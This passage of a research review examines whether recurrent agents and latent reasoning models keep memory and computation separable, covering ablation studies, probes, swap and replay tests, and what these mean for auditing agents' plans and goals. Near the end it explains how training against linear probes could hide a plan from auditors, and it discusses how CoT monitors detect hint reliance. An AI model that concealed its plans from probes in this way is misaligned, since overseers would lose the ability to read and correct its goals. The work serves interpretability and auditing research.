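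To find out which past observations an agent relies on, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure they call recall density. For an episode that has reached step $n$, it starts from the share of the agent's total sensitivity that belongs to the observation at step $t$:

$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \big\lVert \partial Q_n(a) / \partial o_t \big\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \big\lVert \partial Q_n(a) / \partial o_i \big\rVert_1}.$$

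Here $Q_n(a)$ is the agent's estimate at step $n$ of the value of action $a$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of the derivatives over all pixels. The recall density is the average of these shares over many episodes, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In a fully observed game, the right estimate depends only on the current image, so older images should have no influence. But in every game and every memory design, images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share of the influence, even though the networks had a direct connection that let the policy bypass the memory. The researchers call this pattern value smearing and suspect that the agents had fitted their estimates too closely to the sequences of events their own behaviour usually produced.

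Recall density measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can miss stored information. Once the tanh unit has settled on a colour, a small disturbance shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step, leaving less than 0.02% after five steps. Recall density would therefore assign almost no weight to the cue, even though the unit's value depends entirely on it. Similarly, an agent may still remember old images that have a low recall density, although a high density does show that they affect its estimates.

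The researchers also tested how this sensitivity affects decisions. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single image, and ran the agents on the altered recordings. The noise changed the relative values of the actions, sometimes enough to change the agent's choice. In a pole-balancing game, one corrupted image could still change the choice 50 or 100 steps later. In another test, they shuffled the first few images of an episode. Each image was familiar, so the effects came from the memory rather than the vision network. Wang and colleagues call this recurrent state contamination.

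Contamination makes ablations harder to interpret. Overwriting a subspace at step 3 may harm a decision at step 50 because it left the network in an unusual state that persisted, even if the decision never needed the erased content. An analyst therefore needs to compare the ablation with an equally large disturbance that removes nothing relevant. The benchmark's own tests change the observations, and the network's dynamics determine where the disturbance spreads, so these tests cannot show which part of the state serves a particular function.

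### Keeping a cue and replacing it

Storage may involve more than one ability. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping a cue with replacing it. Agents walk down one or more corridors, each of which begins with a cue to turn left or right at its far end. Each new cue makes the previous one useless, so an agent with several corridors has to overwrite old cues as well as keep the current one.

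The table shows the share of episodes in which each agent took every turn correctly, with corridor lengths varying at random from 1 to 10 steps. Fast and Forgetful Memory stores past inputs as traces that fade at set rates, while an LSTM learns when to forget.

| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

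When corridors were all 10 long, Fast and Forgetful Memory scored 1.00 for up to five corridors, so it could replace cues on a predictable schedule. Forgetting alone can't explain its scores of zero with random lengths, because an agent that walked to each junction and guessed would complete three corridors in 1 of 8 episodes, a score of about 0.13. The agent with Fast and Forgetful Memory must also have failed to learn something more basic about the task.

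Shchendrigin and colleagues then replaced the LSTM with a GRU and with a simple recurrent network that has no gates. The ungated network succeeded in few settings. The GRU did better, but it handled unfamiliar corridor lengths less well than the LSTM. They conclude that learned gates, especially an adaptive forgetting mechanism, help an agent rewrite its memory. Because each design was trained separately, the comparison shows which designs can learn the task but doesn't identify which part of a trained state does the rewriting.

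The same study shows how easily a crossover can be misread. In a simple task where an agent has to reach a single coloured cube, Fast and Forgetful Memory scored 1.00 and the LSTM only 0.52, the reverse of their ranking on several random corridors. This has the form of a double dissociation, but it is between two designs and two tasks that differ in many ways. (When the task had three cubes that could jump to new places, every design scored zero.)

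An ablation could mislead an analyst in a similar way within one agent. In the maze task, a late planner has to replace its record of its current square after every move, while the recall variant only requires it to keep a colour. An ablation that damages the agent's ability to replace stored information would therefore impair route-finding but not recall, and the analyst might mistake this for damage to computation.

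### Overwriting a robot's memory

*μVLA* (2026) comes closer to the ablations needed here because it intervenes on the recurrent state of a trained agent. The agent is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. *μVLA* adds 64 memory tokens to the model, each a list of 4,096 numbers, which the network updates and carries from one step to the next.

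In one simulated task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps and an empty table for five more. Five cubes then appear, and it has to pick the one with the matching colour. The best version of the agent succeeded in 94% of episodes. The researchers replaced all of the memory in three ways, each throughout the episode:

| What replaced the memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9% |
| Zeros | 0% |
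| The memory's own first value | 36% |

The agent clearly depends on its memory, but how much its performance drops depends heavily on what replaces that memory. A robot that had forgotten only the colour and picked a cube at random would succeed about 20% of the time. Replacing the memory with noise or zeros left the agent well below that, which may mean that these replacements disrupted more than its memory of the colour. The comparison with chance isn't conclusive, though, because a version trained the same way without memory tokens also succeeded in only 9% of episodes.

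Freezing the memory at its first value is the most informative of the three interventions. The network computes that value when the coloured cube is already in view, so the value can contain the colour. Freezing reduced performance from 94% to 36%, a large loss, although the paper describes it as preserving performance on such tasks. Part of the reason may be that the memory normally tracks which phase of the task the robot is in, as well as the colour, since it changed sharply when the cue disappeared and again when the five cubes appeared.

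When the task was to intercept a moving object, freezing lowered the success rate from about 47% to 7%. This is a larger proportional loss than in the colour task, as you would expect if interception requires continual updating. The result is only a weak single dissociation, because freezing badly harmed both tasks and the study has no ablation with the opposite pattern. Overwriting all 64 tokens at once also cannot distinguish different functions within the memory. The changes were concentrated in a small subset of tokens, so a finer ablation could start with those.

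*μVLA* also compares agents whose memory can and can't carry over planned movements. In the standard design, the memory tokens can't read the movements the network is about to make, so the memory can't simply copy them. The researchers removed this restriction from a version of the agent whose memory is a slow running average. Success on the colour task fell from 44% to 25%, while success at pushing the cup that hides a ball rose from 77% to 94%. This fits the idea that observed cues and planned movements compete for the same memory. But the two versions were trained separately, so chance differences in training may account for some of the change.

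### Decoding past and future positions

Agents that roam a large world may hold information about the past and the future in partly different units. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents with 512 units to survive on a 96-by-96 grid. Each agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out in places and returns later, so it helps to remember where food was.

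Linear decoders could use the state at a single step to estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping groups of units, which differed more as the time distance grew. These groups could be separate parts, one used to record where the agent has been and the other to plan where it will go.

However, an agent that knows only its current position can produce much of this result. Let $x_t$ be its position east or west of the starting point, with an average of zero, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between its positions $k$ steps apart. The best linear estimate of how far away it will be $k$ steps later is

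$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+k} - x_t] \approx -(1 - \rho)\,x_t,$$

and the estimate for $k$ steps earlier is the same, as long as the statistics of its movement are steady. With $\rho = 0.5$, an agent 20 squares east of the start was probably about 10 squares further west before and will be again later. These agents often returned to their starting point, so their current position should be a useful guide to both their past and their future. A stronger test would compare the decoders with ones that receive only the current position and direction of travel.

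The agents were also trained to report their position relative to the start. Without this objective, decoding was no better than chance, and performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence that reward alone did not teach the agents to encode their position. The evidence for the two groups of units comes from decoding, so it does not show that either group does a distinct job. The case for distinct jobs would be much stronger if silencing the "future" units made the agent wander but left its memory of food intact, and silencing the "past" units did the reverse.

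### An experiment that varies both demands

The cue-and-maze task can be adapted to vary hidden information and depth of inference independently. The agent sees a red or blue cue at step 0 and a maze from step 5 onwards. It has five ticks to compute before making a single move out of its square. Two exits are open, one leading to the red door and the other to the blue door, so a guess is right half the time. The maze stays in view, and the number of moves is always the same.

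To vary hidden information, the analyst either leaves the cue on screen or removes it after step 0. To vary depth, the analyst places the doors right beside the agent or at the ends of long, winding corridors that it has to trace. This makes four conditions:

| | Doors beside the agent | Doors at the ends of long corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Cue stays in view | Little storage or inference | Mostly inference |
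| Cue disappears | Mostly storage | Storage and inference |

One agent learns all four conditions, mixed at random, until it does about equally well in each. The analyst then uses any of the usual methods to search for a memory subspace and a computation subspace on half of the mazes, and runs the ablations on the other half. To ablate one subspace, the analyst overwrites it after every state update with the values it had at the same step of another episode. When the cue is in view, the other episode should have the same cue colour, because a conflicting colour could mislead an agent whose route-finding is intact.

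The most useful conditions are the ones that mainly require a single job. The following success rates are invented, for an agent that scores 95% in both conditions when undamaged. If the roles are separable, the results might be:

| Subspace overwritten (invented results) | Hidden cue, nearby doors | Visible cue, distant doors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory candidate | 52% | 93% |
| Computation candidate | 92% | 55% |

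If they are inseparable, the results might be:

| Subspace overwritten (invented results) | Hidden cue, nearby doors | Visible cue, distant doors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory candidate | 58% | 60% |
| Computation candidate | 61% | 62% |

In the first table, each ablation reduces performance on one task to near chance and barely affects the other. In the second, both ablations reduce performance on both tasks, and the rows differ by at most 3 percentage points. With 1,000 episodes per cell, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences this small would not be evidence of a split.

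The condition with a hidden cue and distant doors helps detect starvation. Overwriting the memory candidate should cause failure there even if the roles are separable, because the agent needs the colour to choose a route. If the analyst then shows the cue again and stops overwriting, a separable agent should recover. The condition with a visible cue and nearby doors helps estimate general disruption, since an ablation that causes failure even there has probably damaged the agent's ability to see or act.

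Several controls deal with the other confounds. The analyst would overwrite both subspaces together to look for backup copies, and overwrite random subspaces that carry as much of the state's variation. With the cue in view, the analyst could also overwrite the memory candidate only once, at step 3, when the agent has nothing to remember and hasn't begun a route. Any loss would then indicate contamination. The whole procedure should first succeed on a network built by hand with separate parts. Otherwise, a result like the one in the second table could just mean that the search chose the wrong subspaces.

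A mixed result is at least as plausible as either table. Overwriting the memory candidate might impair both tasks, while overwriting the computation candidate impairs only route-finding. This would happen if the agent kept its half-finished routes in the same subspace as the colour and extended them elsewhere. The analyst could check this by training the agent with different numbers of ticks. An agent that found the route in a single update would have no half-finished route to carry between updates, so overwriting the memory candidate should not impair its route-finding.

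### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have run this experiment in a single agent. The studies that come closest each have some of its elements:

| Study | Agent must remember hidden information | Depth of inference varies independently | Intervention on the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | In half of the versions | No | None directly; altered images |
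| Shchendrigin and colleagues | Yes | No | None; different designs |
| *μVLA* | Yes | No | Whole memory replaced |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Yes | No | None; decoding |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | No | No | Selected channels overwritten |

Driscoll and colleagues found half of a double dissociation. This is the best partial result, although their networks responded to signals instead of acting in an environment.

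POPGym Arcade already has some of what the full experiment needs. It can switch a game from partial to full observation in the middle of an episode, so an analyst could erase part of an agent's state and then show the agent the missing information. Its Navigator game also combines a hidden map with path-finding, but it lacks a set of levels in which the paths get harder to find while the amount of hidden information stays the same.

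## What inseparable roles would mean for auditing plans and goals

An auditor checks what an agent will do and why, and may have to reach a verdict before anyone knows how the agent's state divides between memory and computation. The auditor wants to read the agent's plan, tell goals it is pursuing from instructions it remembers, and remove a plan or goal without harming anything else. If plans and memories share the same directions in the state, each of these tasks can appear to succeed when it has failed.

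### Reading a record as a plan

A probe that predicts an agent's next move may only be reading the previous move. Suppose the agent in the maze task works out one move at a time and keeps a record of the move it just made. If the mazes are mostly straight corridors and 80% of moves repeat the one before, a probe applied before the agent has worked out its next move can be right 80% of the time even though the state contains no plan. The auditor can detect this by scoring the probe only on moves that turn a corner. A probe that reads the previous move gets all of these wrong, while one that reads a planned route should do about as well as on other moves.

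*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* guarded against a related error by comparing its probes with probes that received only the board. That baseline suits Sokoban, where the board contains almost everything the agent needs. In the maze task, the view is blank from step 6 onwards, so a probe that received only the current view would have no information to use, and almost any probe on the state would outperform it. A fairer baseline would be a probe that is as simple as the one on the state but receives the agent's past observations and moves.

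The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues present the same ambiguity. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, using each agent's history with the patches. The strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited a patch and how many cows it had seen there. History explained only a modest share of the choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.12), but a decoder that predicts an agent's destination could still get part of its accuracy from a record of where the agent has recently been.

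### Telling a goal from a fact

Suppose the auditor studies the agent in a single maze and finds a direction in its recurrent state that takes opposite values after red and blue cues. The value persists from step 5 to step 9, and reversing it sends the agent to the other door. This direction might encode a fact (the cue was red), a goal (reach the red door) or a half-finished inference (the correct door is on the left, but the agent has not yet found a route to it). Any of these would explain why the edit works.

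The auditor can tell them apart by changing what the agent sees after step 5. In one test, the agent receives a signal to go to the door of the other colour. In another, the two doors swap places while the agent watches.

| What the direction encodes | After the signal | After the doors trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: the cue was red | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Goal: reach the red door | Reverses | Unchanged |
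| Inference: the correct door is on the left | Reverses | Reverses |

These tests work only on an agent that has learned what the signal means and how to respond when doors move. In the original task, the cue always has the same colour as the correct door, so training gives the agent no reason to represent the two colours separately. There may be no answer to whether such an agent holds an instruction or a goal until someone extends the task. Training on the extended task could also change the arrangement the auditor wanted to study.

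An auditor who watches behaviour still faces the problem. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design the test environments. The maze task lacks full observability, so an agent that goes to the blue door after a red cue may be pursuing a different goal, or it may have forgotten the colour.

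### Deleting a plan along with the history

Suppose the agent sees the maze, works out that the correct door is on the left, and then discards the colour of the cue, which it no longer needs. Its state now holds the map and the decision to go left. The auditor objects to the route, perhaps because it crosses a square that the agent should avoid, and erases the decision so that the agent will find another way to the same door. The state still holds the map but no longer records which door is correct, so the agent chooses the correct one only half the time.

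Before the deletion, anyone could have recovered the colour from the state, because the map shows that the left door is red. The decision was part of the agent's only record of the cue. If the auditor checks only whether the agent still follows the old route, the deletion may seem successful.

Resetting the whole state removes plans more thoroughly, but also removes everything else. In Sokoban, the agent can then look at the board and plan again. But in the maze task, a reset just before the move at step 7 erases the colour, the maze, the agent's square and its route. If the agent then moved at random, it would complete a particular three-move route once in $4^3 = 64$ attempts on average. We can't tell from this failure whether the state contained an unwanted goal, because an agent without one would fail too.

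The auditor can show the cue and the maze again after the reset to check whether the agent can still find a route. But an unwanted goal may also return if the weights rebuild it from the same observations.

### Storing and computing on alternate steps

Auditing would be easier if a model stored information at some steps and computed at others, because the auditor would know when to look for each. Researchers have reported this pattern in latent reasoning models, which are language models that reason by feeding vectors, often called latent thoughts, back into themselves instead of writing their reasoning in words. These models usually still have access to the original question when they answer, unlike a recurrent agent whose view has gone blank.

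*Scratchpad Thinking* reports that when CODI, a model of this kind, solves numerical problems, it alternates between storing numbers at even-numbered steps and operating on them at odd-numbered steps. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps. The paper presents this cycle as groundwork for auditing.

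Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared CODI with several control models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They decoded numbers from the steps of an arithmetic problem and found a similar alternation, with different strength and timing, in an ordinary GPT-2 model that had learned to write out its reasoning but had no training in latent thoughts. Another control replaced the vectors that CODI feeds back with learned, fixed inputs, and its intermediate results were readable more often than CODI's. An auditor who relied on the readable numbers alone could therefore find the same alternation in a model that does not reason the way CODI does. These controls do not refute the interventions in *Scratchpad Thinking*, which tested effects on the model's answers.

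The latent thoughts also mattered more on some tasks than on others. When Aswal and colleagues removed all of CODI's thoughts, its accuracy fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic but stayed at 80.0% on a task that required following links in a graph. For Coconut, another latent reasoning design, removal lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic and from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task. The researchers trained a separate copy of each design for each task, so training can make the same design depend heavily on its thoughts for one task and hardly at all for another.

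### Three degrees of inseparability

How much an auditor can claim depends on why the roles appear inseparable. In the mildest case, the roles can be separated but current tools have missed the split. For example, a search limited to linear subspaces would miss a split that appears only after a nonlinear change of coordinates.

A split may also exist only for a particular task or reader. For example, we can tell whether the direction encodes a fact or a goal only if the task includes a signal that reverses the rule. Similarly, the colour whose encoding rotates by 90 degrees at every step is a usable memory only for a reader that knows the current step.

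The most serious possibility is that no admissible description separates the roles, meaning none within the range of coordinate changes, tasks and readers that the auditor fixed in advance. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that carries only the log-odds uses one number as both its record of the sounds and its conclusion from them.

| Audit claim | Tools have not found a split | A split holds for one task or reader | No admissible split exists |
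|---|---|---|---|
| Given this state and these observations, the agent will go left | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| This edit sends the agent to the other door | Survives where tested | Survives where tested | Survives where tested |
| This subspace holds the plan and no memory | Unproven | Survives for that task or reader | False |
| Editing the state deleted the plan and kept the memory | Unproven | Survives for that task or reader | False |

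The claims that hold in all three cases are about what the agent does, while those that fail assign a role to part of the state. None of the cases supports the claim that the agent has no other plan, because probes and edits test only for content the auditor thought to look for. The table therefore omits that claim.

An auditor will rarely know which column applies. A failed search for a split is compatible with all three, and ruling out every admissible split requires a proof or a network small enough to analyse completely. A cautious auditor would treat the lower two claims as unproven unless a double dissociation supports them, and would then report the tasks on which it held.

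### Tests that need no split

Much useful auditing arguably does not require separating memory from computation. Researchers have read and redirected the plans of Sokoban agents without settling whether the path channels are memory or computation. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's action as intended in about 99% of cases by editing the channels that represent the next move. These channels give an auditor little warning because they represent only that move. Edits to the channels for box movements, which represent moves further ahead, succeeded somewhat less often.

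Other tests treat the state as a whole. In a swap test, the auditor runs two episodes, copies the entire state from the first into the second at the same step, and lets the second continue. If the view is blank from then on, the result is known in advance because the state is all the agent has to act on. The agent will act as it would have in the first episode, apart from any randomness in its choices.

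The test becomes informative when the agent's state can conflict with what it sees. Suppose the maze stays in view and the auditor copies in a state from an episode with the same cue but a different maze. An agent that follows a stored route will start making moves for the other maze, while one that works out each move from what it sees will still reach the correct door. The auditor learns whether a stored route controls the agent without locating the route in the state.

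Swaps can also correct a misleading ablation. *CALR* (2026) describes a latent reasoning model that answered 43% of questions correctly. Deleting its latent vectors or replacing them with random ones reduced this to 1%, but accuracy was 42% with vectors from a different question and 43% with the same constant vectors for every question. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but they did not have to contain anything about the question. The drop to 1% alone might have suggested that the model did its reasoning in those vectors. A second model stayed close to its usual 53% under all of these changes, so it made almost no use of its vectors.

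Swapping everything at once can also reveal an influence spread over many parts. Aswal and colleagues ran models on one question while inserting activity from another, and measured how far the output moved toward the other question's answer. On arithmetic, inserting any single latent thought had a small effect in CODI and Coconut, but inserting all of them at once had a large effect. On the graph task, inserting thoughts had no effect.

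### Changing one past observation

In a replay test, the auditor changes one past observation, runs the agent again with everything else the same, and compares its choices. Changing the cue from red to blue at step 0 should send the maze agent to the other door. If it goes to the same door, the cue did not determine its choice. The auditor can run this test without knowing where the agent stores the colour or when it turns the colour into a route.

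Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used a comparison of this kind to check other auditing tools. They gave small language models the same question with and without a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint, $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without, and $y_{\text{hint}}$ the answer that the hint suggests, the model counts as relying on the hint when

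$$\hat{y}_1 \ne \hat{y}_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}}.$$

The researchers then tested whether monitors could detect this reliance using only the run that included the hint. Some models reasoned in words, some in latent vectors, and some answered directly. A probe on the model's activations as it produced its answer was the most consistently accurate monitor. Success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

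This is encouraging for an auditor who cannot separate the roles. The comparison establishes whether the hint changed the answer, and a probe can learn to detect this whether the model still stores the hint or has already used it to reach a conclusion. But the probe may not transfer well. On questions from a different dataset, monitoring largely held up for mathematics but got worse for general question answering. Ferreira and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to exploit hints, because some did not do so reliably. The results may therefore not hold for behavior that arises in ordinary training.

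Replays are harder for an agent that acts. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that data for analysing such agents must form coherent trajectories that the agent could experience. If a changed observation makes the agent turn left instead of right, the rest of the recording shows places it would not have reached. Letting the environment respond to the new actions avoids this, but then the later observations also differ from the recorded ones.

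The altered observation should also be natural, such as a blue cue in place of a red one, because Wang and colleagues found that noise in a single image can contaminate the recurrent state for many steps. Changing one observation can fail to reveal a memory that has two sources. If the agent sees the cue at both step 0 and step 2, changing either one alone may have no effect, even though the agent relies on the colour.

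Whole-state tests therefore show what affects the agent's choices, but the auditor can't use them to distinguish a goal from a fact without adding tests like the rule reversal. They also provide no way to remove one item and keep the rest. An agent that misbehaves only after a rare sequence of observations will pass every test that leaves out that sequence.

### Training the roles apart

A developer could instead train an agent in a way that encourages separation. Architectures with separate channels can limit what enters memory, although the recurrent channel may still compute. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried a less direct method, pruning. They removed connections with small weights while training their foraging agents, aiming to remove 90% of the weights. At long time distances, the units that helped decode past positions and those that helped decode future ones were more distinct in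 pruned agents than in unpruned ones. Decoding was also more accurate.

Agents with 512 recurrent units performed about as well with pruning as without it, but a pruned network with 128 units underperformed, so pruning may require a larger network. The evidence that training can aid audits is still weak, because decoding does not show that an auditor could delete a plan from the pruned agents and leave their memories intact.

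A more direct method would reserve part of the state for memory and penalise the agent during training whenever a linear probe could read its next move from that part. But the agent could avoid the penalty without separating memory from computation. Let $p = \pm 1$ stand for a plan to go left or right, and let $k = \pm 1$ be an irrelevant detail that is equally likely to take either value whatever the plan. If the memory part stores $k$ and $kp$, no linear probe on it can read $p$, but the network can recover $p$ by multiplying the two. Training would then have hidden the plan from auditors who rely on linear probes. A developer who uses such a penalty should check the result with other kinds of probe and with interventions.

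Separation can also require an agent to remember more. In a 5-by-5 maze, an early planner can store its four-move route in 8 bits and forget everything else. If the auditor wants to be able to delete the route and have the agent plan again without seeing the maze again, the agent must also remember the colour of the cue and whether each of the 40 possible walls is present. The total is then 49 bits, not counting the doors and the agent's own square. The difference would be greater in a larger world, and the agent would be storing most of this information only in case someone deleted its plan.
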